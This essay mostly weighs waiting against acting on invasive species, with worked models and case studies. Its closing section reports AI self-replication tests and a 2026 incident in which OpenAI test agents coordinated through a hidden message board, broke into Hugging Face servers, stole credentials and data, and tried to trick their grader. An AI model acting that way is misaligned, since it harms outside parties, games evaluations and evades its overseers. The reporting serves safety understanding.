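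The timing of a crash matters as well as its probability, because damage accumulates every year that the population stays large. If an invader's yearly damage is a tenth of the removal cost, waiting for even a certain crash costs less than removal only if the crash comes within ten years. Some giant African snail populations take 20 years or more to crash. Waiting 20 years would cost less than removing the snails only if their yearly damage were below a twentieth of the removal cost.

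The formula also assumes that removal works. If a campaign costs C and succeeds with probability s, and failure leaves the manager where she would have been had she waited, she should use C/s in place of A. If the campaign against the fast spreader has a one in four chance of success, A rises from 1 to 4 and the break-even probability falls from 89 to 22 per cent. EPPO reports roughly that success rate for Californian weed infestations of 100 to 1,000 hectares. A low chance of eradication can therefore justify waiting even where a bust is unlikely. But a failed campaign often reduces the population for a while, so dividing by s somewhat overstates the case for waiting.

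### Waiting with surveys

So far we have assumed that the manager chooses once between waiting and acting and can't revise that choice later. If she instead surveys the population midway and acts if it is still growing, she avoids the worst of K.

Suppose that surveys of the fast spreader cost 0.1, and that acting midway if no bust has come keeps the total cost to 2. B rises from 0.5 to 0.6, because the manager pays for the surveys whether or not a bust comes, but K falls from 5 to 2. The break-even probability drops from 89 to 71 per cent. For the slow spreader, surveys that cost 0.05 and reduce K to 1.25 lower the break-even probability from 33 to 25 per cent.

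However, p is now the chance of a bust before the midway point, because a later one would come after she had already acted. If the fast spreader has an 80 per cent chance of a bust, and a quarter of those busts would come after the midway point, p is 60 per cent. Waiting then costs 1.16 on average with surveys and 1.4 without them, so the surveys are worth paying for if she waits. Acting now is still better, at a cost of 1. If the surveys miss the invader, K climbs back towards 5.

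### What the option to act later is worth

The gain from waiting to learn more, called option value, doesn't depend on the population collapsing. Economists calculate it with real-options models adapted from finance. A financial option lets its holder buy something later without requiring it. A manager who hasn't yet acted has a similar choice, which she gives up when she spends the money.

Suppose a manager can control an invader for $100,000, which she can't get back. The invader will do either $300,000 of future damage or none, with equal odds, and she will know which in a year. Waiting that year costs $20,000 in damage. The expected future damage is $150,000, so an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits favors acting now. But if she waits, she loses $20,000 for certain and has only an even chance of needing to spend the $100,000, for an average total of $70,000. Waiting therefore saves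 her $30,000 on average, and this saving is the option value.

Two changes to the example reverse the answer:

- If the year of waiting costs $60,000 in damage, waiting comes to $110,000, and she should act now. The damage is as irreversible as the spending, so a fast invader makes delay expensive.
- If she can recover $80,000 by stopping control once the damage proves mild, acting now costs only $60,000 on average. This is why it matters whether control means a cancellable trapping contract or the release of a foreign insect.

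Managers can learn about a population by acting as well as by waiting. *Learning-by-catching*, which models control of an invasive population of unknown size, counts the information gained from control as a second benefit of acting. For example, trappers who catch 300 snakes in a week can better estimate how many there are.

### How dense should a pest be before anyone treats it?

In a real-options model, the manager usually ends up with a trigger, a level of invasion below which she waits and above which she acts. Saphores and Shogren (2005), in *Managing exotic pests under uncertainty*, derive one for a pest whose density, X, changes partly at random:

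dX = μX dt + σX dz

Here μ is the average growth rate, σ the volatility and dz a random shock. Damage per year is FX^δ, where F sets its scale and δ sets how steeply it rises with density. Each treatment costs C and leaves a fraction ω of the pests alive. With a discount rate of ρ, their formula for the trigger density, x*, can be rearranged as:

F(x*)^δ (1 − ω^δ) = ρC × (1 + δθσ²/2ρ)

θ is the positive solution of ½σ²θ(θ − 1) + μθ = ρ. The left side is the yearly damage that a treatment removes at the trigger density. On the right, ρC is a year's interest on the cost of the treatment, and the bracket shows how far volatility raises the bar. If there is no volatility, the bracket equals 1, and the manager should treat as soon as the damage removed equals the interest. The next table gives the value of the bracket at a discount rate of 8 per cent, when damage rises with the square of density.

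| Average growth rate | No volatility | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 40% a year | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

If a treatment costs $100,000, the yearly interest on that money is $8,000. The manager should treat a perfectly predictable pest once treatment would prevent $8,000 of damage a year. If the pest is volatile, she should wait until treatment would prevent about $37,000 of damage a year for a slow-growing pest, or about $14,500 for a fast-growing one.

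Saphores and Shogren explain the effect of volatility partly by the fact that a very volatile pest is more likely to decline on its own. So their model, unlike most of the others, gives some weight to spontaneous decline. If the pest that grows 5 per cent a year on average with a volatility of 0.5 were left untreated for 20 years, about three-quarters of such populations would be smaller than when they started. But the average population would be 2.7 times larger, because a few would have grown enormously. Expected damage therefore rises even though most of these populations shrink.

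The model exaggerates the size of those few enormous populations because it sets no upper limit on density. In *The effects of variation in management objectives on responses to forest diseases*, Dangerfield, Whalley and colleagues report that adding a realistic ceiling on the infected area leads to earlier control. The triggers in the table may therefore be too high for an invader in a small lake or wood.

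The pest density at which a manager should treat depends very little on how effective the treatment is. For a pesticide that leaves a quarter of the pests alive, that density is only about 3 per cent higher than for one that kills them all. The manager will have to use the weaker pesticide more often, which raises the total cost, but its weakness doesn't justify waiting much longer to treat.

Saphores and Shogren also ask how much a manager should spend on studying a new pest before she treats it. In their second model, she can't treat until the study is finished, and the pest keeps growing in the meantime. The less certain she is about how long the study will take, the more she should spend on speeding it up. The need for more research is therefore a good reason to wait only if somebody is paying to get the research done quickly.

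Delay can also change which methods will work. *An Options Based Bioeconomic Model for Biological and Chemical Control* (Marten and Moore, 2010) models the hemlock woolly adelgid, an Asian insect that kills hemlock trees, in western North Carolina. Releasing predatory beetles is usually enough if managers find and respond to an infestation promptly. Once it has grown large, the best policy is a more expensive combination of beetles and insecticide. Beetles are cheap partly because they find the pest on their own, but they can't be recalled, so managers should be more certain that action is justified before releasing beetles than before spraying.

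### Slow invaders and fast ones

Sims and colleagues calculated triggers for five species, using the approach from Sims and Finnoff's 2013 work and records of each species' yearly spread. A trigger is how far a species should spread before managers commit to irreversible control. The triggers in the table assume no uncertainty about how damage rises with range. The last column divides each trigger distance by the species' average speed of spread to give the time it would take to spread that far.

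| Species | Average spread (km a year) | Volatility of spread | Distance before acting (km) | Years to get there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bighead carp | 8.6 | 28.0 | 405 | 47 |
| Japanese beetle | 9.1 | 8.6 | 350 | 39 |
| Silver carp | 18.3 | 25.7 | 424 | 23 |
| Muskrat | 21.8 | 18.3 | 442 | 20 |
| Cereal leaf beetle | 87.0 | 50.9 | Act at once | 0 |

The 47-year wait makes sense in the model because damage starts low and grows slowly. Each invasion initially does $5,000 of damage a year. By the time the bighead carp have spread 405 kilometres, they do about $11,000 a year, whereas stopping the five invasions would cost between $736,000 and $75 million each. A fish that wiped out a rare mussel in the first river it reached would not fit this pattern. The waits get longer when managers are unsure how quickly damage will rise. At the highest level of uncertainty tested, managers should, under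 the model, let the four slower species spread between 526 and 665 kilometres before acting.

These results apply only to control that managers can't undo, such as releasing a predator or permanently separating two river systems. If they can cancel or adjust the control later, the best choice in the model is to act at once against all five species, though usually with a milder policy. Sims and colleagues add that most control can be changed later, which makes waiting hard to justify.

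The paper's advice to act at once against fast, erratic invaders seems to depend much more on their speed than on their unpredictability. Of the five species, the cereal leaf beetle's spread varies the most in absolute terms but the least relative to its speed. The bighead carp, which the paper groups with the predictable species, varies the most relative to its speed. In Saphores and Shogren's model too, volatility strengthens the case for waiting, while fast growth weakens it. Only one of the five species is fast, so the comparison can't show what a manager should do about an invader that is both fast and very erratic for its speed.

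Neither model includes a collapse with its own cause, such as a disease that arrives in year 12. A manager can use the models to justify waiting for information, but still needs a separate estimate of p to justify waiting for a collapse.

### Miconia in Hawaii

Miconia is a Central American tree that forms stands dense enough to shade out everything beneath them. A single specimen was planted in a botanical garden in Tahiti in 1937, and miconia now covers about 65 per cent of the main island. It also reached Hawaii as an ornamental plant. *Control of Invasive Species* (Kaiser, Burnett and Roumasset, 2019) calculates how many trees to leave on each of the main Hawaiian islands to minimise the long-run total of damage and control costs.

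| Island | Trees at the time | Best number of trees | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oahu | 6,890 | 5,495 | Reduce |
| Maui | 111,050 | 8,901 | Reduce |
| Hawaii | 315,000 | 39,937 | Reduce |
| Kauai | 1,540 | 9,171 | Defer control |
| Molokai | 0 | 0 | Keep watching for arrivals |

*Economic lessons from control efforts for an invasive species* (Burnett, Kaiser and Roumasset, 2007) attributes the advice for Kauai to the island's lower tree density and higher search costs, not to any hope that the trees would die out. Treating a tree costs about $13, but crews have to find it first, which is very expensive in the model when trees are scarce. By the model's formula, finding and treating one more tree on Kauai costs about $1,190 when there are 1,540 trees and about $80 when there are 9,171.

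The population grows by about 30 per cent a year, so crews would have to remove about 460 trees each year to hold it at 1,540, at an annual cost of roughly $550,000. Holding it at 9,171 would mean removing about 2,750 trees each year, but it would cost less, at about $220,000 a year for removal plus some $90,000 in damage. The trees would reach 9,171 in about six years, so even this example supports only a short delay, followed by permanent control.

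The conclusion also depends on the assumed search cost and on how damage rises as trees multiply. When Kaiser and colleagues assumed that crews could confine their search to about a thousandth of the habitat, eradication became the best policy on every island. They thought such a narrow search unlikely, because wind and birds carry the seeds. When they instead assumed that the first trees do little damage and later ones do more, the best policy for Oahu switched from reducing the population to letting it grow.

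On the two islands with a cost comparison, doing nothing forever cost far more than the best policy: $3.08 billion against $10.4 million on Oahu, and $4.6 billion against $17.2 million on Maui. If we take the cost of doing nothing as K and the cost of the best policy as A, and assume that a bust would come before any damage, the break-even probability of a bust is above 99.6 per cent on both islands. This overstates K for a manager who would eventually step in. But even if late action kept K to ten times A, she would need a 90 per cent chance of a bust to break even.

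Most of the damage estimate is based on surveys of what households would pay to save a bird species from extinction, about $31 a year for each species. If miconia filled its habitat on Kauai, the value placed on birds would account for about $136 million of the $154 million in yearly damage. Such surveys may overstate what people would really pay, but Kaiser and colleagues found that leaving miconia alone would be the best policy only if damage were more than a hundred times smaller than even their low estimate.

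Kauai's managers did not delay controlling miconia. Smith (2016), in *Managing Miconia*, wrote that they still expected to eradicate it. Crews on foot had recently found four mature miconia trees in an area previously surveyed only by helicopter, where a spreading albizia canopy hid smaller plants from the air, so the managers knew they were missing trees.

During the pandemic, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that crews on Kauai had searched a record area of more than 304 acres on the ground and dealt with over 250 immature plants. The Kauai Invasive Species Committee's *Invasive Species Detection, Control, and Outreach on Kauai* (2024) reports 3,893 immature and 21 mature plants on only about 208 acres in the year to April 2024. The crews may have been searching more heavily infested patches, or the population may have grown. Either way, eradication was taking longer than the managers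 had hoped in 2016, as a model with high search costs would predict.

That doesn't show that waiting would have been better. Smith writes that one tree can produce over 20 million seeds a year, which can survive for up to 20 years. Kaiser and colleagues allowed for buried seeds only roughly, by raising the cost of removing each tree. If crews had stopped for six years, trees that matured in that time could have left seeds still sprouting two decades later.

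In 2020, the Kauai Invasive Species Committee reported that, after 30 years of study, a new butterfly might help control miconia. A long study makes more sense before releasing an insect than before pulling up seedlings, because a manager can stop the pulling if it turns out to be unnecessary but may not be able to remove the insect.

### Who estimates the chance of a bust?

A manager with no money left for trapping, or a biologist who has read mostly about populations that collapsed, may overestimate p. They may also estimate the wrong thing, since p is the chance that this particular population will collapse soon enough to keep B low, and then stay low. About a quarter of the introduced birds that Aagaard and Lockwood studied collapsed and stayed low for at least three years. Even if that rate applied to invaders, it would be below the 33 per cent needed for waiting to cost less than acting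 in the case of the slow spreader.

Overestimating p costs much more with some invaders than with others. Suppose the manager believes that the fast spreader has a 95 per cent chance of a bust, but the true chance is 60 per cent. Waiting will then cost 2.3 on average, more than twice the cost of acting. If she makes an error of the same size with the slow spreader, believing the chance is 50 per cent when it is 15 per cent, waiting will cost 1.22 on average, only about a fifth more than acting.

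An imprecise estimate can still be good enough. If one adviser puts the fast spreader's chance of a bust at 40 per cent and another at 80, the manager doesn't need to resolve the disagreement, because both figures are below the break-even point of 89 per cent. The same is true if they give those figures for the slow spreader, because both are above its break-even point of 33 per cent. Studying p is useful only when its plausible values fall on both sides of the break-even point.

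Suppose p is equally likely to be 10 or 60 per cent. For the slow spreader, a study that revealed the true value would save the manager an average of 14 per cent of the cost of control, so she could reasonably pay up to that much for it. For the fast spreader, the study would save her nothing, because she should act in either case.

Even a fairly good warning sign of a bust may not justify waiting. Suppose one in ten populations will bust, and a test flags 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. Of 1,000 populations, it flags 80 that will bust and 180 that won't. A flagged population therefore has only a 31 per cent chance of a bust, still just below the chance needed to justify waiting for the slow spreader.

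The costs are uncertain too. *Interpreting life-history traits of miconia (Miconia calvescens) through management* says that little is known about the expected costs, returns and outcomes of control operations. A and K may therefore be no easier to estimate than p. Managers may also undervalue action that only postpones damage. In a survey by McIntosh, Shogren and Finnoff (2007), people were willing to pay to delay harm from aquatic invaders even when the harm was inevitable. A campaign that delays an invasion by ten years has some value even if it fails to eradicate the invader, and counting that value raises the break-even probability.

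The break-even probability also depends on whose costs are counted. Suppose most of the damage from the fast spreader would fall on neighbouring land, so that the owner's share of K is 1.2 instead of 5. If she would still bear all of A and B, her break-even probability is 29 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for everyone together. If the probability of a bust is between those two figures, waiting has a lower expected cost than acting for her, but a higher one for everyone together.

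Dangerfield and colleagues find something similar in a model of forest disease, even though the model includes only each owner's own benefits. If the disease harms timber and wildlife to different degrees, an owner who grows trees for timber and one who keeps them for wildlife may act at different times, and one of them may never act. Subsidies can narrow the gap, depending on their type. Paying part of the start-up cost leads owners to begin control sooner but also to stop sooner, whereas paying part of the yearly cost leads them to begin sooner and continue for longer.

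## Where has holding back been the better choice?

An invader is worth leaving alone if it does little harm, or if it is likely to collapse before it does much. Garlic mustard, a woodland herb from Europe, may meet both conditions in parts of North America. Ken Thompson told Michigan Public (2017) that people perhaps shouldn't try to control it, because the advantage such species have over their competitors slowly declines as both evolve.

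### The decline of garlic mustard

Garlic mustard grows as a low rosette in its first year, then flowers, sets seed and dies in its second. Botanists first recorded it in the United States on Long Island in 1868, and it now grows across much of North America. It releases chemicals that harm the soil fungi that supply many native plants with water and nutrients. Land managers came to regard it as one of the worst invaders of eastern forests, and volunteers still pull it up in spring.

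Bernd Blossey, a plant ecologist at Cornell University, and other researchers set up permanent plots to measure the effect of insects they hoped to release against garlic mustard. Instead, they recorded the plant declining on its own, as Blossey, Nuzzo and colleagues (2021) report in *Residence time determines invasiveness and performance of garlic mustard*. They counted seedlings and mature plants in fixed squares of half a square metre, according to *Data on long-term demographic information for Alliaria petiolata in eastern North America*. The sites ranged from New Jersey to Illinois, and the longest records covered more than ten years.

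The researchers used these counts to project each population's growth rate, the number by which it multiplies in a given period. Suppose each flowering plant drops 200 seeds, a tenth of them sprout, a fifth of the seedlings become rosettes, and a quarter of the rosettes flower. Each plant leaves 200 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 1 successor, so the population holds steady. If only an eighth of the rosettes flower, the population halves every generation.

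The populations were projected to grow at first. Their projected growth rates fell the longer the plant had been in a place, and at most sites the population was eventually projected to shrink.

Blossey wrote in *Garlic Mustard Management Update* (2018), advice posted on a forestry blog, that the plant had become much scarcer at every site. That could be true even though some populations were growing, since a population can grow and still be far below its old density. But a manager at one of the growing sites couldn't assume that the decline would last.

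Blossey thinks that microbes harmful to garlic mustard build up in the soil where it grows, while other plants seem unaffected. Experiments with sterilised soil support this, although the 2021 paper calls it only a potential mechanism. The plant may also become less toxic. According to Michigan Public, Richard Lankau's team found that after several decades, large populations produce less sinigrin, the source of one of the plant's main toxins.

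### The advice against pulling

In 2018, Blossey recommended that people stop removing garlic mustard, except where pulling a few plants well away from any established population could halt a new invasion. He suggested planting native species instead and protecting them from deer with fences or cages. He wrote that garlic mustard declines rapidly only where nobody controls it, often within five to ten years of arriving, though he wanted more observations to confirm the timing. He argued that pulling prevents the microbes that harm the plant from building up. *Invasive garlic mustard hurts native species* (Main, 2021) reports that he also worries that people who pull the plant may spread its seeds and trample native species.

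Nobody had tried to control garlic mustard in any of the 16 plots, according to *Science meets the “restoration” industry*, a post on a blog critical of eradication projects. The plots can therefore show that the plant declines without weeding, but not that weeding would have slowed the decline. To test that, researchers would need to compare weeded and unweeded plots in the same woods.

Personal accounts conflict. A volunteer wrote in the Lakeville Journal's *what about pulling garlic mustard* that almost ten years of pulling across 15 acres had led to less garlic mustard and more native plants. A landowner who commented on Blossey's advice had pulled for five years and thought that the neighbours, who never pulled, had less of it. Neither could know what would have happened without pulling. Yet Hetzler (2021) wrote in a regional newsletter article, *when doing nothing is better*, that research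 had "clearly shown" avoidance to be the best way to manage the plant.

The work needed to eradicate garlic mustard is a reason to hold back whatever the microbes do. Main describes a study led by the ecologist Jeffrey Corbin at a site in north-eastern New York. To eradicate an established population, people would have to pull nearly every plant every year for a decade, because up to a fifth of the seeds wait years before sprouting. If they pulled only 90 per cent of the plants, the job could take 50 years. A manager whose whole forest is full of garlic mustard therefore has little chance of eradicating it anyway, so she loses little of that chance by leaving it alone.

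### Does it decline everywhere?

Rodgers, Scanga and colleagues (2022) doubt that the decline is universal. Their review, *Where Is Garlic Mustard?*, found several reports of dramatic decreases over years or decades, but also one of an increase. About half of the 123 field studies they could classify by scale covered a single site. Only 12 covered three or more states or provinces, and just two of those used field data collected over a decade or so.

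Rodgers and colleagues also warn that single-site studies may overrepresent dense infestations. An unusually dense patch is more likely to thin than to thicken, just as the highest count in a series is usually followed by lower ones. If Blossey's team put its plots where garlic mustard was thriving, which would make sense for testing insects, this could explain some of the decline. But the effect should mostly appear in the first few years, so it doesn't explain well why growth rates kept falling as patches aged.

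Hancock and Stinson (2023), in *Trait variation and long-term population dynamics of the invasive Alliaria petiolata*, surveyed garlic mustard at Harvard Forest in Massachusetts in the mid-2000s and again in 2015 and 2016. They studied plants along the forest edge, deep under the trees and in between. The first surveys pointed to growth in all three habitats, but the later ones projected a decline only deep under the trees. Plants at the edge were the largest and produced the most seed, so they may have been replenishing the population inside the forest.

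Hancock and Stinson suggest eradicating the edge populations, which is hard to reconcile with Blossey's advice to leave established plants alone. Their sampling areas were all within about 275 metres of one another, so their result may apply only to that forest. But garlic mustard had been there since at least 1979, so unless the edge patches were much younger, five to ten years is too short a wait in some places.

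Other plants may take far longer to decline. *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions* combines experiments on alien plants that had been in their regions for 6 to 523 years. Native plants' resistance to them weakened at first and strengthened again only after about 200 years. The statistical evidence for this upturn is weak, but the results give managers no reason to expect other weeds to fade in ten years, as garlic mustard sometimes does.

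### How much harm does it do?

Blossey and Mark Davis also doubt that garlic mustard does much damage. Davis writes on the same blog that his six years of monitoring in a Minnesota oak wood revealed no substantial effect on other plants. He and Blossey put more of the blame on introduced earthworms and on deer, which eat native plants and avoid garlic mustard. Rodgers and colleagues agree that garlic mustard isn't a strong direct competitor and that deer usually help it. If this is right, fencing out deer would help a wood's native plants more than weeding would.

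Some evidence counts against holding back. *Sabotage in the understory* (Perkowski, 2026) reports measurements of 65 native plants near Pittsburgh, taken in a garlic mustard removal experiment that has run since 2006. Trilliums and false Solomon's seal photosynthesised less where garlic mustard grew. The trilliums seemed to be short of nutrients and the false Solomon's seal short of water. Both suffered more after the trees came into leaf. Perkowski has not yet linked these effects to changes in native plant numbers, so the results don't directly contradict Davis.

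Garlic mustard does more obvious harm to the West Virginia white, a native butterfly that is now scarce. According to Main, the butterfly prefers to lay its eggs on garlic mustard rather than native mustards, and all the eggs it lays there die. A manager with these butterflies in her woods may have good reason to pull garlic mustard that another manager could leave.

### Crayfish that destroy their own shelter

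Rusty crayfish in northern Wisconsin offer only mixed support for waiting. People released them there as live bait in the mid-twentieth century. ECO Magazine's *Invasive Crayfish Sabotages its Own Success, Study Says* describes a 2019 study in which Eric Larson, David Lodge and co-authors analysed population trends in 17 lakes between 1972 and 2017. The crayfish were declining in about half of the lakes, but in some others a single trap could still catch 50 to 100 of them.

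Larson's team filmed the lake beds and found that rusty crayfish had declined only in lakes with mud or sand at the bottom. In rockier lakes, numbers stayed high or kept rising. The crayfish hide from fish, otters and wading birds among rocks or, where there are none, among water plants. But they also uproot the plants and clip their stems, so those on muddy bottoms had destroyed their only shelter. In some lakes, plants once grew at 50 to 60 per cent of the trapping locations and now grow at about 5 per cent. Larson thinks parasites, predatory fish and climate may also have contributed to the declines.

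A manager could use this finding to decide where not to wait. She has no reason to expect the crayfish population to crash if her lake has a rocky bottom. In a muddy lake she has some reason to expect a crash, but only after the crayfish have destroyed the plants. Waiting there would make sense if she cared only about the number of crayfish, or if the plants were already gone.

The plants may not come back. Earlier work by Lodge and colleagues suggests that too few seeds remain, although Flood and colleagues mention lakes where water plants recovered fully. Larson doesn't endorse doing nothing, even about species known to decline on their own. He would rather keep the next invader out, since control is expensive and often fails.

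### When control makes things worse

Holding back can also be the better choice when the available treatment may make the invasion worse. About 14 months after baiting, red imported fire ants had reportedly returned at a higher density than before. This could happen if the bait also killed native ants, leaving fire ants from untreated land with less competition. A manager who counted the ants only a few months after baiting might have considered the treatment a success.

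Trying to control an invader can also spread it. Haubrock and colleagues point out that cutting or digging up Japanese knotweed can create fragments that grow into new plants.

Removing a predator can harm the species it was eating. After crews removed cats from Little Barrier Island in New Zealand, rats preyed more on Cook's petrels, a threatened seabird, and the petrels' breeding success fell. *Modeling herbivore functional responses causing boom-bust dynamics following predator removal* (Haller-Bull and Bode, 2021) cites this case and also describes how removing an invasive predator too quickly may cause a native plant-eater to multiply beyond what the vegetation can support and then crash.

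Haller-Bull and Bode simulated 1,000 invented communities of vegetation, native herbivores and invasive predators under ten levels of predator control. They measured each crash by how far the herbivores fell below their original number. For example, if 400 wallabies increase to 1,000, fall to 100 and then settle at 600, the crash counts as 75 per cent. The control helps the wallabies in the long run, but a bushfire could wipe them out while there are only 100. The simulations included only communities that would have been stable without control. They note that researchers have proposed such crashes as the explanation for two declines of Australian mammals, but have not confirmed this.

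These cases are mostly arguments against a particular treatment. A manager with cats and rats could try to remove both, and one with foxes could remove them more slowly. But if the only treatment a manager can carry out is likely to backfire, leaving the invader alone is better.

### Spreading a disease instead of waiting for it

Once researchers know why an invasive population declines, managers may be able to cause the decline themselves. Tawny crazy ants, which come from South America, have formed dense infestations, often several kilometres across, in Texas and the south-eastern United States, where they rapidly eliminate most native ants. In *Pathogen-mediated natural and manipulated population collapse in an invasive social insect*, LeBrun, Jones and colleagues (2022) followed 15 of these populations over nine years. Many carried a microsporidian, a parasite related to fungi that lives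 inside the ants' cells.

Every infected population in the study declined, and 62 per cent disappeared. Infected populations typically shrank by 86 per cent from one year to the next, while uninfected ones went up and down with no overall trend.

The parasite kills colonies mainly in winter, when the ants normally raise almost no young. Healthy workers live long enough to raise a new generation in spring, but many infected ones do not. Infected populations typically shrank about 60-fold between autumn and spring, then grew about 8.6-fold over the summer. At those rates, a population falls to about a seventh of its size each year. Many diseases spread more slowly as their hosts become scarcer, so some hosts survive. This parasite spread through the connected nests before ant numbers had fallen far enough to slow it.

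To test whether the parasite was the cause, the researchers put infected workers and young into two other populations. The ants didn't attack the newcomers, because all the tawny crazy ants in Texas behave as one colony. The infection peaked in about 200 days at both sites. The ants had disappeared from the 91-hectare study area at the first site after 2.6 years, and from the 12-hectare area at the second after two years.

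The second site provides the better evidence. Some ants collected at the first site before the release already had light infections, so that population might have collapsed anyway. At the second, the researchers had sampled 106 nests on 28 occasions over three years and found no infection. This is only one clean experiment, but its result agrees with what happened in the naturally infected populations.

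Introducing the parasite saved a lot of time. Of eight populations that started without it, six caught it without the researchers' help, between 5 months and 9.5 years after sampling began. Infected populations then took four to seven years to disappear. A manager who relied on natural infection might wait from about four and a half years to more than sixteen for a population to disappear, and the parasite might never arrive. During that time, the ants would keep killing native insects.

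The method may not work on other invaders, because it depended on a parasite that spreads from nest to nest before it does much damage, and on ants that accept ants from other nests. A manager would also want to know whether the parasite harms native ants, since it couldn't be removed once released. In this case the parasite was already spreading through the region, so moving it to another infestation was less risky than importing a new parasite.

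### How to wait

Leaving garlic mustard unpulled is easiest to defend where eradication is unrealistic, the plant is doing little harm and similar populations nearby have declined. Delaying conventional control of the crazy ants was also reasonable, since nobody had managed biological control of any social insect on this scale and the research soon produced a better option. In both cases, researchers had evidence of what was causing the decline and kept monitoring the populations. The crayfish study also has a plausible cause and decades of records, but in the muddy lakes most of the damage comes before the population crashes.

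Managers can prioritize populations using the four states that Haubrock and colleagues define by spread and visible harm. The last column in the table is not part of their scheme.

| Spread | Visible harm | Priority | Room for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Low | Monitor, or eradicate as a precaution | Cheap for now, but may lose the best chance of eradication |
| Limited | Measurable | Eradicate if possible, reduce the damage and prevent spread | Very little |
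| Visible | Low | Contain, and block the routes to more sensitive places | Some, in places the invader already fills |
| Visible | Measurable | Contain, protect the most valuable areas and reduce the harm | Some, where control would achieve little |

The first row is the hardest case, because it is difficult to justify spending money on a population that seems harmless, even though it will never be easier to eradicate. Garlic mustard could be in the last row in one county and the first row in the next. A population can also change rows, so managers have to keep surveying it.

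She also needs to decide beforehand what would make her act. Haubrock and colleagues recommend stating an objective in measurable terms, such as protecting a certain native species while keeping the invader below a set number, for a set time and within a yearly budget. If the plan is to wait and then eradicate, the trigger has to be low enough that crews can still cope when they arrive. While growth is still close to exponential, the highest safe trigger, T, is:

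T = M / e^(rd)

M is the largest population that crews could eradicate, and r is the yearly growth rate. The delay, d, is the longest time, in years, that could pass between the population reaching T and crews starting work. It includes the interval between surveys and the time needed to hire people.

In the invented lake, the crayfish population grows at a rate of 0.9 a year. Suppose crews could eradicate up to 4,000 crayfish, the manager surveys every year, and hiring takes six months. The delay is then 1.5 years, so the trigger is about 1,000 crayfish. If she surveys only every three years, the trigger falls to about 170, which a survey could easily miss. Surveying less often saves money but can make it impossible to act in time. If her surveys typically find only half of the crayfish, she should halve the count at which she acts.

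The timing of counts also matters for garlic mustard. Rodgers and colleagues note that first-year and second-year plants tend to dominate in alternate years, so a wood full of flowering plants one spring may have few the next, even though nothing has improved. The manager should compare counts two years apart or average each pair of years. She could also have volunteers weed some plots and leave others, to test whether pulling delays the decline in her wood. She should set a date, perhaps ten years away, to reconsider waiting if the unweeded plots haven't thinned.

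A manager who waits still has to keep the plant out of places it hasn't reached, because the species would keep spreading even if every old patch collapsed. Rodgers and colleagues cite herbarium records showing that its rate of spread tripled in the 1960s and has not slowed since. Main reports that all the researchers agree that preventing new invasions is important, and Blossey's advice makes an exception for them.

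Hancock and Stinson write that about 95 per cent of the seeds land within 1.14 metres of the parent plant. Most distant patches therefore probably start from seeds carried by people, animals or floods, so trails, car parks and stream banks are good places to search. Pulling nearly every plant every year for a decade is unworkable across a whole forest, but one person can do it for a dozen plants beside a car park.

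## What has ended the spread of AI systems so far?

Managers can leave garlic mustard alone in some woods because researchers have recorded it declining for years in similar woods. A self-spreading AI system is one that copies itself, or extends its activity to more computers, without its operators' permission. Before expecting such systems to burn out, meaning to stop spreading without anyone acting to stop them, we would want records of ones that people had left alone, and there are hardly any. In the 2026 incidents that AI companies have described in most detail, AI systems broke into other people's computers but did not copy themselves.

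### What an AI system needs to spread unaided

An AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, that a program uses to produce the model's output. To spread unaided, a model would need a copy of its own weights. This is an obstacle only if the developer keeps them private, since anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The model would also need computers powerful enough to run the weights, which it could break into or, if it had money, rent. It would then have to move the weights there, start the new copy and keep it running after the computers' owner noticed something odd.

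The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests these abilities separately with a set of 20 tasks called RepliBench. One task requires a model to pass the identity checks that a bank would make, and another requires it to buy computing time from a cloud provider. UK AISI runs the tests in a sealed environment, with simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible.

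According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these tasks, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. UK AISI still thought models unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. The models were fairly good at obtaining money and computers, but struggled to install themselves on the computers and keep their access.

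Weakness at the later steps greatly lowers a model's chance of completing all of the steps. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of success at each of the first two steps and a 30 per cent chance at each of the last two, it will complete all four about 6 per cent of the time. But if nobody notices its failures and it can try 50 times, it has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Low odds on a single attempt are therefore reassuring only if somebody is likely to notice a failed attempt.

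The tests are better at ruling out self-replication than at confirming it. UK AISI reasons that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can might still fail in practice because the tasks are simplified. Rising scores therefore give less reason to be confident that models can't spread, but they don't prove that any model could. The tests also measure what models can do when asked, and UK AISI had found no evidence of models trying to replicate on their own.

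These findings cover models released up to October 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. Later assessments have looked at a related danger, "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run inside a company without its permission. (An agent is a running instance of a model that can use tools and carry out long tasks.) The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assessed this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months". In July, agents at OpenAI gained access to other people's computers and kept it for days, although they did not install copies of themselves there.

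### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an internal research model trained to be very persistent. Researchers launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work on its own task in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal server, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

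Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents' goal was to trick the program that marked the test, and they sought data held by Hugging Face that might show how the program worked.

The agents did not copy themselves. The models kept running at OpenAI while the agents' commands ran on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. The agents took credentials, private data and four code repositories, but OpenAI doesn't list model weights among what they took. The agents that joined the attack later were also launched by OpenAI's researchers, and they joined because they came across the messages. The agents spread themselves only in the sense that they extended their activity to computers they had no permission to use.

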